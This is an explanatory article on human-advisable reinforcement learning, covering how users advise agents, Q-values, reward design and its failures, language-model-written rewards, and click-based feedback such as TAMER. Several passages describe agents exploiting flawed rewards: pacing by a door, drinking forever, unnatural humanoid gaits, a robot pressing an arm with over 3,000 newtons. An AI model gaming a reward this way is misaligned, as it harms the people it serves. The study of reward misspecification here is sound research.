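# Human-advisable reinforcement learning: adjusting an agent's behaviour through user feedback during training

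## What human-advisable reinforcement learning is and how it differs from human-in-the-loop learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for each action, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that bring higher total scores. Human-advisable reinforcement learning adds a user who watches the training and gives advice, which the agent uses to adjust its behaviour. The user does not need to know how to program, and the advice should take little effort to give, such as a click, a word, or perhaps a sentence.

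Guan, Verma and colleagues used the term "human-advisable reinforcement learning" in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a talk for the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, and gave two examples. A passenger in a robot taxi wants the car to slow down while he drinks his coffee, and a person at home doesn't want the robot vacuum to clean the room during an online meeting. Neither request is part of the task a manufacturer would train the machine to do, and another customer may want the opposite.

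### The taxi as a learning agent

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2021), lists its five components: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is what the agent takes into account at one moment. For the taxi, that means its position, its speed, the cars around it and perhaps the picture from a cabin camera. An action is something the agent can do next, such as hold its speed or slow down. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The environment reward is the numerical score that comes from the task itself, rather than from anything the user says.

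Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the taxi earns 10 for setting the passenger down and nothing at any other time, and that at full speed the drop-off comes with the third action. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which each reward shrinks by the discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, holding speed gives a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If the taxi slows for one step and then resumes, the drop-off happens on the fourth action and the return falls to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

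Those two figures are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent expects if it takes the action and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the return that the policy can expect from the next state s′, and the sum runs over all the states that might come next. From Q-values follows the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the current policy would do. Guan and colleagues write it as

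A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the policy's own choice in state s. For a taxi whose policy is to hold speed, slowing down has an advantage of 7.29 − 8.1 = −0.81, and holding speed has an advantage of zero. An advantage of zero marks an action that the agent rates as the best available; a negative one marks an action that it rates as a mistake.

This calculation doesn't include coffee, so slowing down scores −0.81 whether or not the passenger is holding a cup, and further training on the same reward will only make that estimate more precise. To get what he wants, the passenger has to change how the agent ranks the two actions when he is holding a cup, without changing the ranking in other states. The taxi's inputs must also differ depending on whether he has a cup, because otherwise no policy can treat the two situations differently, however much advice he gives.

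The agent does not start out with correct Q-values. A common method, Q-learning, revises an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate, and the maximum is taken over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the taxi's journey has only three steps and all its estimates start at zero. The first trip changes only the value of the last action before the drop-off. The second trip passes a fraction of that value back one step, and the value of the first action doesn't change until the third trip. In realistic tasks, a deep neural network has to estimate the values from images. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the talk, puts the number of training samples that standard methods need in the millions.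 This need for data is the oldest reason for involving a person in the process.

### The 2021 definition and its difficulties

The talk defines human-advisable reinforcement learning as learning in which a human trainer monitors the process and the agent adjusts its policy according to the trainer's advice, given in a form that is intuitive and takes little effort to specify. The definition leaves that form open. If the advice is only a good-or-bad label, human-advisable learning is the same as TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009.

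The definition and the two cases do not quite fit together. The cases show a customer using a finished product, while the definition describes a trainer who watches the product as it learns. The two agree only if the taxi keeps learning with passengers aboard, or if somebody else trains it in advance on their behalf. Training in advance is much easier to build, but it defeats part of the purpose, since the trainer would have to guess who drinks coffee and who is late for a train.

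The vacuum is also the harder case of the two. The taxi's passenger wants the usual job done slightly differently, which hurts task performance only a little. The vacuum's owner wants the machine to stop doing its job for an hour. If the environment reward is based on dirt collected, the vacuum gets no reward while standing still, so the learning algorithm treats obedience as failure.

Guan and colleagues name three challenges. The first, which they call a quandary, is that human feedback is expensive and sparse, while deep networks need a great deal of data. In their user study, people trained an agent to score well in a driving game, and some trainers gave only good-or-bad labels. Those trainers produced an average of 2,405 labels each in a session of at most thirty minutes, far fewer than the millions of samples the agent would otherwise draw from the environment.

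The second challenge is the lack of a shared vocabulary, which the talk calls a missing lingua franca. The passenger thinks in terms of coffee, cups and going slowly, while the network computes with pixel values and unnamed internal quantities. Without shared terms, the designer falls back on numerical labels, which carry little information. If the passenger presses "bad" as the taxi takes a bend at speed while he is drinking, the label doesn't show whether he objects to the speed, the bend, the route or the distance to the car in front. Many more labels, in many more situations, would eventually separate these possibilities, but feedback is scarce.

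Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue at more length for a shared vocabulary in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, a position paper. (Subbarao Kambhampati and Lin Guan worked on both this paper and the talk.) If people and machines could exchange only raw images, videos and trajectories, they argue, the mental load on the people would be intolerable. Symbols reduce that load if they already mean something to the user. Abstractions that a network forms for its own efficiency are unsuitable, because nothing makes them match human concepts. The paper also acknowledges the proposal's difficulties. Somebody must collect the concepts, and the system must then learn what each one refers to in its own inputs, a step known as grounding, which will produce noisy results. The list of concepts will usually be incomplete, so the system may explain a user's wish in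 the terms it has when the right term is missing. A taxi with concepts for "bend" and "speed" but not "cup" could conclude that this passenger dislikes fast bends.

The third challenge is the communication channel. People like to communicate in several ways at once, and Guan and colleagues want channels that take no effort to use and that the agent can easily interpret. This problem is separate from vocabulary, though the two tend to occur together. A passenger and a taxi might share the concept of a cup, but the passenger might have only two buttons to press, neither of which can convey why the action was bad. Or he might be able to point at the cup on a screen but have no word for it in common with the taxi. Guan and colleagues pursued the second possibility in EXPAND, their system for learning from judgements accompanied by marked image regions.

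### From Turing to the advice-taking learners of the 1990s

The complaint that labels carry too little information is more than seventy years old. Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He described the principle of reinforcement learning, that a punishment makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur and a reward makes them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things this way, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

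Turing also saw that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. In modern terms, each label carries at most one bit, so picking one rule out of a thousand candidates takes at least ten labels, even if the teacher chooses every question perfectly. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in some symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey these orders, and the teacher could then teach mostly by giving orders.

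In the essay, he also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine. He described learning as a search for behaviour that pleases the teacher, adding in parentheses that some other criterion might take the teacher's place. He mentioned this alternative only briefly, but later researchers had to choose between satisfying the person and optimising a score.

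In *Programs with Common Sense*, presented in 1958, John McCarthy (1960) proposed a symbolic "advice taker", a program whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". They would need little or no knowledge of the program or the facts it already held. McCarthy preferred declarative sentences, which describe a situation, to the imperative sentences of ordinary programming, partly because the effect of a declarative sentence depends less on the machine's prior state, so the instructor has less to find out beforehand. In his example, the program holds facts such as "I am at my desk", "the car is at home" and "one can drive within the county", and is told that the speaker wants to be at the airport. From these it should deduce that the speaker should walk to the car and drive.

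This scheme has no environment reward. The user states the goal, so there is no score for the user to conflict with. The difficulty was in what the words meant. In the printed discussion, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to McCarthy's use of the relation "at". McCarthy's deduction needed "at" to be transitive, so that someone at a desk that is at home is also at home. Bar-Hillel replied that if "at" means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, it cannot be transitive, or everything would be next to everything else. His objection has lasted because it concerns the gap between a term in the machine and the word a person has in mind.

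McCarthy's advice taker was a proposal that he had not begun to program. According to Najar and Chetouani, the first working advice-taking system came around 1980, when Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues built a card-playing agent that took concepts, rules and heuristics written in the programming language LISP. The same group divided advice taking into five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, convert that into something usable, integrate it with what the system already knows, and judge its value. For "slow down while I am drinking coffee", the second step is to parse the sentence. The third is to turn "slow down" into a speed and "drinking coffee" into a pattern in the cabin camera's picture. The fifth allows the system to judge the advice as poor, which seems more sensible in a card game than in a car taking advice from its passenger.

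Reinforcement learning agents began taking advice in the 1990s. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch a Q-learning agent and make occasional suggestions at any time, written as instructions in a simple programming language. Najar and Chetouani class these as hand-written programs, so the advice came from a person, but not in a form an ordinary user could produce. The method inserted each instruction directly into the neural network that computed the agent's values, and reinforcement learning then refined it along with the rest of the network. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at any stage of training, and later advice could add further gains.

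This setup nearly matches the 2021 definition, in which an observer gives a learner suggestions during training. The difference is that Maclin and Shavlik measured success by expected reward, and the refinement they describe as a virtue also depends on reward. If someone had given their learner the rule about coffee, each later trip would have provided evidence that slowing down delays the drop-off, but none that it pleases the passenger, so training would have tended to weaken the rule. The larger ambition of software that "tunes itself to specific users" was already present in a National Science Foundation award to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which began in 1996 and supported work on the same technique. However, the gains in expected reward are evidence about performance on the task, not about how well the learner suited particular users.

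### Judging what happened and saying what to do

Najar and Chetouani found that writers use "advice" loosely, for constraints, preferences over states or actions, explanations, instructions, feedback and even demonstrations. They define it as teaching signals that the teacher can communicate without executing the task. This excludes demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task for the agent to imitate. The most useful division within advice is between evaluative feedback, a judgement of something the agent has already done, and informative advice about what it should do next. Corrective feedback has features of both, since it responds to a past action by specifying a better one.

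| What the passenger conveys | Kind of signal | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad", just after a fast bend | Evaluative feedback | Which action would have been right, and what made this one wrong |
| "You should have slowed down there" | Corrective feedback | In which other states the correction holds |
| "Slow down now" | Informative advice for the present state | How long it applies, and whether it applies next time |
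| "Slow down whenever I am drinking coffee" | Informative advice in the form of a general rule | What "slow down" and "drinking coffee" correspond to in its own inputs |

The difference matters more when the agent has more actions to choose from. If the taxi can only hold speed or slow down, "bad" after holding speed is equivalent to an instruction to slow down. If it chooses among twenty combinations of steering and speed, "bad" rules out only one. The general rule in the last row covers a whole class of states at once, but it is also the only signal in the table that the agent can't use until it understands the words. Evaluative feedback requires almost no vocabulary, which partly explains why so much research has started there.

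In the survey's account, a teacher supplies general rules before learning begins, and signals tied to a particular moment come during learning. The coffee rule is general, but the passenger thinks of it during a ride, probably just after the first spill. Maclin and Shavlik had already allowed for rules given at any time.

### Where human-in-the-loop learning differs, and where it does not

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is any reinforcement learning in which a person supplies signals while the agent learns. Read literally, this definition includes the coffee drinker, but Guan and colleagues state that human-advisable learning "generalizes from" human-in-the-loop learning and has challenges of its own. Their abstract presents EXPAND as a contribution to human-in-the-loop learning, while their last paragraph calls it a promising approach toward the more general problem of human-advisable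 learning. If they are comparing sets of methods, human-in-the-loop learning seems to be the more general category, because every advisable learner has a human in its loop, while many human-in-the-loop learners take no account of what the human personally wants. The claim makes better sense if it is about purposes. Much human-in-the-loop research studies how a person can help an agent learn a given task sooner, and human-advisable learning also lets the person influence what the task is.

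The amount of human access to the learning process also doesn't distinguish human-advisable reinforcement learning from human-in-the-loop learning, because a much older scheme already gave people access to nearly all of it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a "protocol program" placed between the agent and the environment. Everything that passes between the two goes through this program, which can consult a human at any point. The human can change the actions that reach the environment, the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives, or any combination of these. Both the agent and the environment remain black boxes to the human, so the same protocol works with any learning algorithm.

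In one example, an agent moves through a small grid with lava pits. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the human blocks the action before it reaches the environment, tells the agent that it is still in the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or worse. The agent never falls in, and it soon stops trying to enter the pits. It isn't told that a person intervened, so it treats the penalty and unchanged position as if they came from the environment.

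Abel and colleagues used programs in place of people in their experiments, reasoning that a real person would have too much to do and would slow the training. In Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, they added a heavy penalty for excessive paddle speeds to the game's reward, and a program blocked those speeds. During 400,000 actions of training, an agent without this protection learned to avoid the penalty and nearly matched the protected agent's average performance, but its total return for the whole period was about five times worse. Another program stopped a simulated taxi from trying to drop its passenger anywhere except the destination, which helped two learning algorithms earn more reward. The experimenters judged success in both cases by the task score.

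Abel and colleagues also make this aim explicit in their mathematics, where the design problem is to maximise the expected discounted reward from the environment. Suppose the human's estimates of the Q-values are never off by more than β, and the protocol blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state. They prove that the protocol then never blocks the best action, because the human can underestimate that action by at most β and overestimate a rival by at most β. By the same reasoning, any action that remains is at most 4β worse than the best. This result is reassuring for anyone who cares about the environment reward, but worrying for the man with the coffee, because holding speed is the best action by that reward and the protocol will therefore never block it.

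A protocol program can also change which behaviour is optimal. It can block any chosen set of actions in any chosen states, including fast driving with a cup in view, or it can alter the reward. In the invented example above, suppose that the passenger takes a single sip and the protocol deducts 1 if the taxi holds its speed during that step. The value of holding speed drops from 8.1 to 7.1, below the 7.29 for slowing down, so the taxi slows. Some changes to the reward leave the optimal policy as it was. Researchers who want to speed up learning without side effects often use potential-based shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each reward, where φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along a journey these additions cancel, apart from the term for the starting state, so every action available in a state gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of actions stays the same.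 This kind of shaping can help the taxi learn its usual behaviour sooner, but it cannot make the taxi slow down when the passenger takes a sip.

Owain Evans, a co-author of the scheme, came close to the advisable view in his slides about it, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*. He gives the goal as agents that safely learn policies aligned with human preferences. Beside the procedure for blocking and penalising actions, he notes in parentheses that the human "interactively defines a new MDP" (Markov decision process). The deduction for the sip does this, because the passenger has changed the reward that the taxi maximises.

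Human-advisable and human-in-the-loop learning differ more clearly in aim than in mechanism, but the aim does not separate them completely. TAMER and related methods let a person supply all the reward, yet researchers have always counted them as human-in-the-loop methods. The type of signal is a weaker distinction. Human-advisable learning is supposed to accept whatever feedback people find easy to give, in their own terms, but natural language and gestures also appear throughout the older work that Najar and Chetouani survey. The 2021 talk adds the requirements that the signal be able to carry reasons and conditions and that an ordinary user be able to produce it.

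The remaining point of comparison is whether the agent reports back. For Kambhampati and colleagues, an advisable system also explains itself, using the same vocabulary in which it takes advice. They argue that people decide what to tell a machine based on what they expect it to do. A passenger who believes that the taxi slows for cups, when it actually slows for bends, will give the wrong correction unless an explanation corrects his belief first. The scheme of Abel and colleagues rules out such explanations by design, and they list the agent's inability to ask the human informative questions among its disadvantages. But the talk's own definition, in which the trainer monitors and the agent adjusts, does not require the agent to report to the user either. EXPAND replays stretches of the agent's behaviour and asks the trainer to comment on them, which shows the trainer what the agent did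 but not why.

By these measures, EXPAND was tested as a human-in-the-loop system. Most of its experiments used simulated teachers, and success meant a higher score in a video game or a simple taxi task for the same number of samples. Guan and colleagues write that such agents could also follow wishes that the existing reward omits, which is plausible, but higher game scores are not evidence for it. A taxi that takes the passenger's coffee into account scores 7.29, while one that ignores it scores 8.1, so comparing only those totals would make the advice look harmful.

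A more direct test of any method is whether the user can obtain behaviour that the environment reward does not specify. An experimenter can check this by keeping the environment reward fixed and changing the user. For example, one passenger might want a slow ride so he can drink his coffee, while another wants to reach the station quickly. The method passes if the same taxi drives differently for each passenger after a similar amount of advice.

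## What it costs to write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour

If the manufacturer wrote the coffee drinker's wish for a gentle ride into the reward beforehand, the taxi could satisfy it without any advice during training. This approach has several advantages. A reward function is a short piece of mathematics or code. An engineer can read it, work out which of two rides scores higher before any car moves, and reuse it next year with a better learning algorithm. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto use the reward to state what the agent should achieve and leave the agent to find out how. By contrast, a trainer who gives advice during learning leaves a long record of clicks and comments, from which nobody can predict what the car will do at a junction.

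People without technical training can read simple rewards too. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 people tables of the points a robot would earn for particular actions in particular circumstances, and asked which of three videos showed the matching behaviour. The participants chose correctly 91% of the time. Designers may also be comfortable writing rewards. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), a study of human subjects, reports that shaping the reward with hints was natural for designers and improved their agents' performance.

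A demonstration can also show the agent what to do. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* that a reward indicates how good a state is but not what else the agent might have done. A recording of a careful driver taking a bend captures the speed, the line and the moment of braking without the driver having to put any of them into words or numbers.

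### A formula for the taxi

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a designer scores each taxi ride like this:

score = 3 × kilometres − minutes under way − w × hard manoeuvres − C × collisions

A hard manoeuvre is a sudden brake or a bend taken too fast. The weight w stands for comfort and the penalty C for safety. The designer starts with w = 0.5 and C = 10, which look reasonable, and compares two ways of covering the same ten kilometres.

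| Ride | Minutes | Hard manoeuvres | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, coffee in the passenger's lap | 12 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Gentle, coffee in the cup | 16 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

With the original weight, the worse ride scores higher. Doubling w from 0.5 to 1 fixes this, but it also changes how the taxi treats a cyclist. Suppose a cyclist wobbles halfway through a gentle ride, and carrying on brings a 5% chance of a collision that would end the trip. A hard brake removes the risk but loses w points. Carrying on risks the penalty of 10 and the 7 points that the rest of the ride would earn, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 17 = 0.85 points. The taxi therefore brakes at w = 0.5 but not at w = 1, where the penalty for a jolt is larger than the expected loss from possibly hitting the cyclist.

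Raising C to 20 makes the taxi brake again, but a taxi that crashes on every other ride still scores better than one that stays parked. A completed gentle ride scores 14 and one that crashes halfway scores 7 − 20 = −13, so the average is 0.5, compared with 0 for staying parked. If the designer wants a taxi that crashes once every million kilometres, or every 100,000 rides, to score no better than a parked one, C has to be about 1.4 million. With a penalty that large, a taxi that crashes often early in training will probably learn to stay parked.

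Even a well-chosen w suits only some passengers. The two rides score equally at w = 2/3, so the coffee drinker needs a higher value and the person late for a train needs a lower one. The designer could make w depend on whether the cabin camera detects a cup, but would then also have to think of the sleeping child and the carsick passenger and set a value for each.

### Rewards that researchers have actually written

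Published rewards for self-driving cars have much the same faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, corresponding with the teams to fill in missing details. They trained no agents. From each formula they calculated the score of two imaginary drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays where it was parked. Nine of the ten formulas allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. (The taxi's formula would do this for any collision penalty below 7.)

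Next they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored as highly as driving under each formula. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still be worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A low crash penalty can also be justified, because an agent that is punished heavily may stop driving before it has learned how. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer should state the true penalty separately and train with a smaller one that rises towards it as the driving improves.

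Eight teams described how they had arrived at their reward formulas, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and trained again. This process tends to catch spectacular failures but miss omissions from the formula. If the formula rewards progress but omits passenger comfort, the agent loses no reward for accelerating hard, and a designer watching from outside the car may not notice the problem.

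These results partly support written rewards, because Knox and colleagues found the faults by arithmetic, which nobody could do with a set of good-or-bad labels. But the papers were still published with these faults. Only one of the ten described its reward and the other settings of the learning problem thoroughly, so most readers could not have repeated the check.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design a reward. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and success was measured by the number of steps it spent without hunger. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along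 with a learning algorithm and its settings.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and ranked the other two states in between. The resulting rewards were −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Each step there earns 0.3, while an agent that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back. The rewards produce this policy even though the ranking sounds sensible, because a small reward adds up when the agent can collect it indefinitely. Of the participants, 83% talked about states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

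Of the submitted rewards, 53% failed to encode the task: in at least one arrangement of the food and water, the best policy under the reward performed differently from the best policy for the task. Most of the failures appeared only when the food and water were far apart. When they were close together, 83% of the rewards worked. The experimenters had given everyone the goal in an exact form, and a function that only gave a reward for each step without hunger would have sufficed with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added hints. A passenger who wants a pleasant ride has no exact measure to start from, and so is likely to have a harder task than the participants did.

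Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward remains good when the learning method changes. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the grid and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Among 107 functions that participants had written, however, the plain task measure performed best for two of the four algorithms. So the textbook advice holds up fairly well when someone can state the outcome exactly, and the problems come mostly from the hints.

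Non-experts did better than this might suggest. In a separate part of their study, Rani and colleagues asked 15 people to write rewards that would reproduce a behaviour shown on video, in three small tasks, one of which involved a self-driving car delivering a passenger. They got 47% of the rewards right, against 18% when they instead listed the facts that should be true at the end. The usual mistake with the lists was to include something true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. When the videos marked which facts had ceased to be true, five new participants got 67% of rewards and 73% of lists right. People rated rewards as more work than lists, and rewards took longer to write, though still only 149 seconds on average against 82 for lists. But these tasks had no randomness and only six or seven facts to consider, and the participants copied behaviour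 that somebody else had chosen.

A reward that works where the designer tested it can fail elsewhere, as in the grid with distant food. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, attribute this to designers writing rewards with particular training situations in mind. They propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and act cautiously in situations the designer hadn't considered. Another remedy is to search in advance for situations that expose a bad reward, though these may not look difficult. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a reward that made the car crash. A program played the designer in that study, and success meant recovering a good reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours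 matches a person's preferences, but warns that the score misleads if the person's stated preferences don't reflect their real ones. To use the score, the designer has to ask the person to judge behaviour, which writing the reward in advance was supposed to avoid.

### The humanoid that runs badly

The taxi's faults all involve reward terms that a designer could name and weigh. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a case in which the terms are hard to name. A widely used set of simulated control tasks includes a humanoid whose carefully built reward combines quantities such as its speed and the force it uses. An agent that maximises this reward learns to run at the specified speed, but it runs unnaturally.

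The humanoid has succeeded according to its reward. To get a natural gait, the designer would have to add weighted terms for features such as arm swing, stride length and body lean, and each weight could upset the others, as comfort upset safety in the taxi example. Most people can see at once that the running looks wrong, but few could write down why. Guan and colleagues call this tacit knowledge. They consider written rewards the more straightforward choice when a person can state the objective explicitly. "Be at the station by nine" is such an objective, unlike "drive nicely".

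### What a demonstration requires

Demonstrations should work well for tacit knowledge, since people can perform what they can't describe. But they must perform it through the robot. A taxi passenger who can drive could take the wheel, if the taxi has one, but then he couldn't drink his coffee as he'd wanted to. To demonstrate walking on a humanoid, the user would have to control dozens of joints through a teleoperation rig (equipment for steering a robot remotely), and knowing how to walk doesn't teach them to do that. In the 2021 talk, Guan and colleagues list the user's lack of expertise, the complicated setup and a bad user experience as reasons why demonstrations are burdensome. A large library of recorded behaviour would spare the user the equipment, but finding the right clip can be frustrating too.

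Demonstrations may not teach an agent to recover from its mistakes. In the simplest kind of imitation, the agent learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. A good driver's recordings contain few states in which the car is drifting out of its lane, so an agent that drifts has few examples to copy, and its next action may take it further from the states it has seen. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step. If it always recovered immediately, it would make about one mistake in 100 steps. If it never recovered and every later action were also wrong, it would make about 37 on average in 100 steps and 114 in 200. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, but because mistakes can compound, a policy can match the recordings closely and still do badly on a long drive.

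A method called DAgger collects examples that cover the agent's own mistakes by letting the agent act and asking the demonstrator what the right action would have been in the states it reached. The demonstrator must then stay available during training to correct the agent, which removes much of the reason to specify everything beforehand.

The time needed to demonstrate a behaviour depends heavily on how much variety the demonstrations must cover. For example, if a hypothetical passenger wanted a gentle style and a hurried style, and each took ten kinds of road and traffic to convey, twenty rides of 16 minutes would take more than five hours. A manufacturer could spread that time over many customers who like the same two styles, but a passenger with an unusual wish would have nobody to share it with. Watkins and colleagues prefer advice partly because pointing out a few places to head for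 is easier than steering an agent through an entire maze. They report that agents trained with advice, some of it from programs and some from people, often needed less human supervision than imitation did. That leaves cases in which demonstrating was less work, and a short task that the user can already perform on the available controls seems a likely one.

### Rewards written by language models

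Since about 2023, large language models have taken over much of the work of writing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A model receives a description of the task, often with the source code of the simulated environment, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each candidate, evaluates the policies and returns the results to the model, which revises the best candidate. In one run of a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards in the first round for making a robot arm press a button. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

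This is the same trial and error that Knox's eight teams went through, with most of the labour removed, and it works as measured by scores on standard benchmarks. The paper reports that such rewards typically perform far better than those written by people. It compares six published methods and adds two of its own that outperform them.

Methods differ in how they judge success. Eureka uses the benchmark's own score to choose which reward to keep, so someone must already have written a measure of the task. RDA, a 2026 method, instead uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to rate frames from the agent's behaviour. An improved version of RDA ranked above all but one of the published methods without using the benchmark score during its search. Language models therefore remove much of the work of writing a reward for simple tasks that people can describe and a camera can capture.

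Some agents that scored well on the benchmark behaved in ways people would not want. Two of the paper's authors watched clips and rated whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. Their judgements of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for a robot arm doing simple manipulation, but only 0.26 for simulated humanoids. Of 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoids, 70 were zero. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

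There were only two raters, and both were also authors with an interest in the results, though they had little to gain from marking their own methods down. The benchmark's hand-made reward was at fault as well as the language models. The paper's authors wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned a comparable reward. The raters agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but only moderately on naturalness, at 0.54. If people differ about what natural movement is, a model can't infer one person's idea of it from a general description of the task.

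*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes part of the gap to task descriptions, which usually state what the agent should achieve but leave out much of how. Rani and colleagues had similarly questioned whether users tell a language model enough for it to write an objective. The passenger who asks for the station doesn't mention his coffee, because he wouldn't need to with a human driver. A capable model might infer that passengers dislike sudden braking and include a term for it, but it can't determine how much delay this passenger would accept for gentler braking, which is the number w in the taxi's formula.

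A language model that writes the reward saves the designer from writing and tuning code, but the user still has to describe his preferences and notice when the description was incomplete. Some of these systems already let people correct the result. Text2Reward lets them comment on the trained behaviour so that the model can revise the reward, and a 2025 method for the driving game Gran Turismo also collects human feedback on the policy it selects. The user is then giving advice, but it takes effect only after retraining. If the taxi's maker used Eureka's procedure, a passenger who said "gentler" after one ride would have to wait while the system trained another eight policies before he could see whether the model had interpreted the comment correctly.

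## The view that simple judgements are enough

The case for simple judgements is that people can evaluate behaviour even when they can neither demonstrate it nor write a reward formula for it. Anyone who understands a task can press "good" or "bad", or say which of two attempts was better, without programming skill or special equipment. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for such people. For their Tetris experiments, they prepared instructions to read aloud to trainers from outside computer science, who would practise for about ten minutes and then train the agent for about fifteen.

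People can also judge some things that they can't do. A taxi passenger can notice that the car's braking has spilled his coffee without knowing how hard it should have braked. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They allow for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can take as much work as finding it.

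The agent still needs a rule for turning a click into a change in its policy. Researchers have treated the click as a reward, as approval that the agent learns to predict, as evidence about which action is right, and as an estimate of advantage. The choice of rule can determine whether the same clicks produce a competent agent or a useless one.

### The click as a reward

The simplest rule gives each label a number and adds it to the environment reward. Najar and Chetouani write this as

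R′ = R + Rʰ

where Rʰ is the reward from the human. If the task has no reward of its own, the labels supply all of it. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning then maximises the total.

Suppose that an agent stands two steps from a door, and that a trainer who wants it to leave pays 1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step away. Payment stops once the agent is through. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight out earns

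1 + 0.9 = 1.9

If the agent instead steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever, it earns

1 + 0 + 0.9² + 0 + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

The agent therefore learns to pace in front of the door. Each of the trainer's judgements was sensible, but the agent added them up as rewards to collect, which the trainer never intended. The same mistake left the agent in Booth's grid drinking forever. The trainer could prevent it by penalising backward steps, but each penalty would have to be more than about 0.71, and few people would work that out before they started training.

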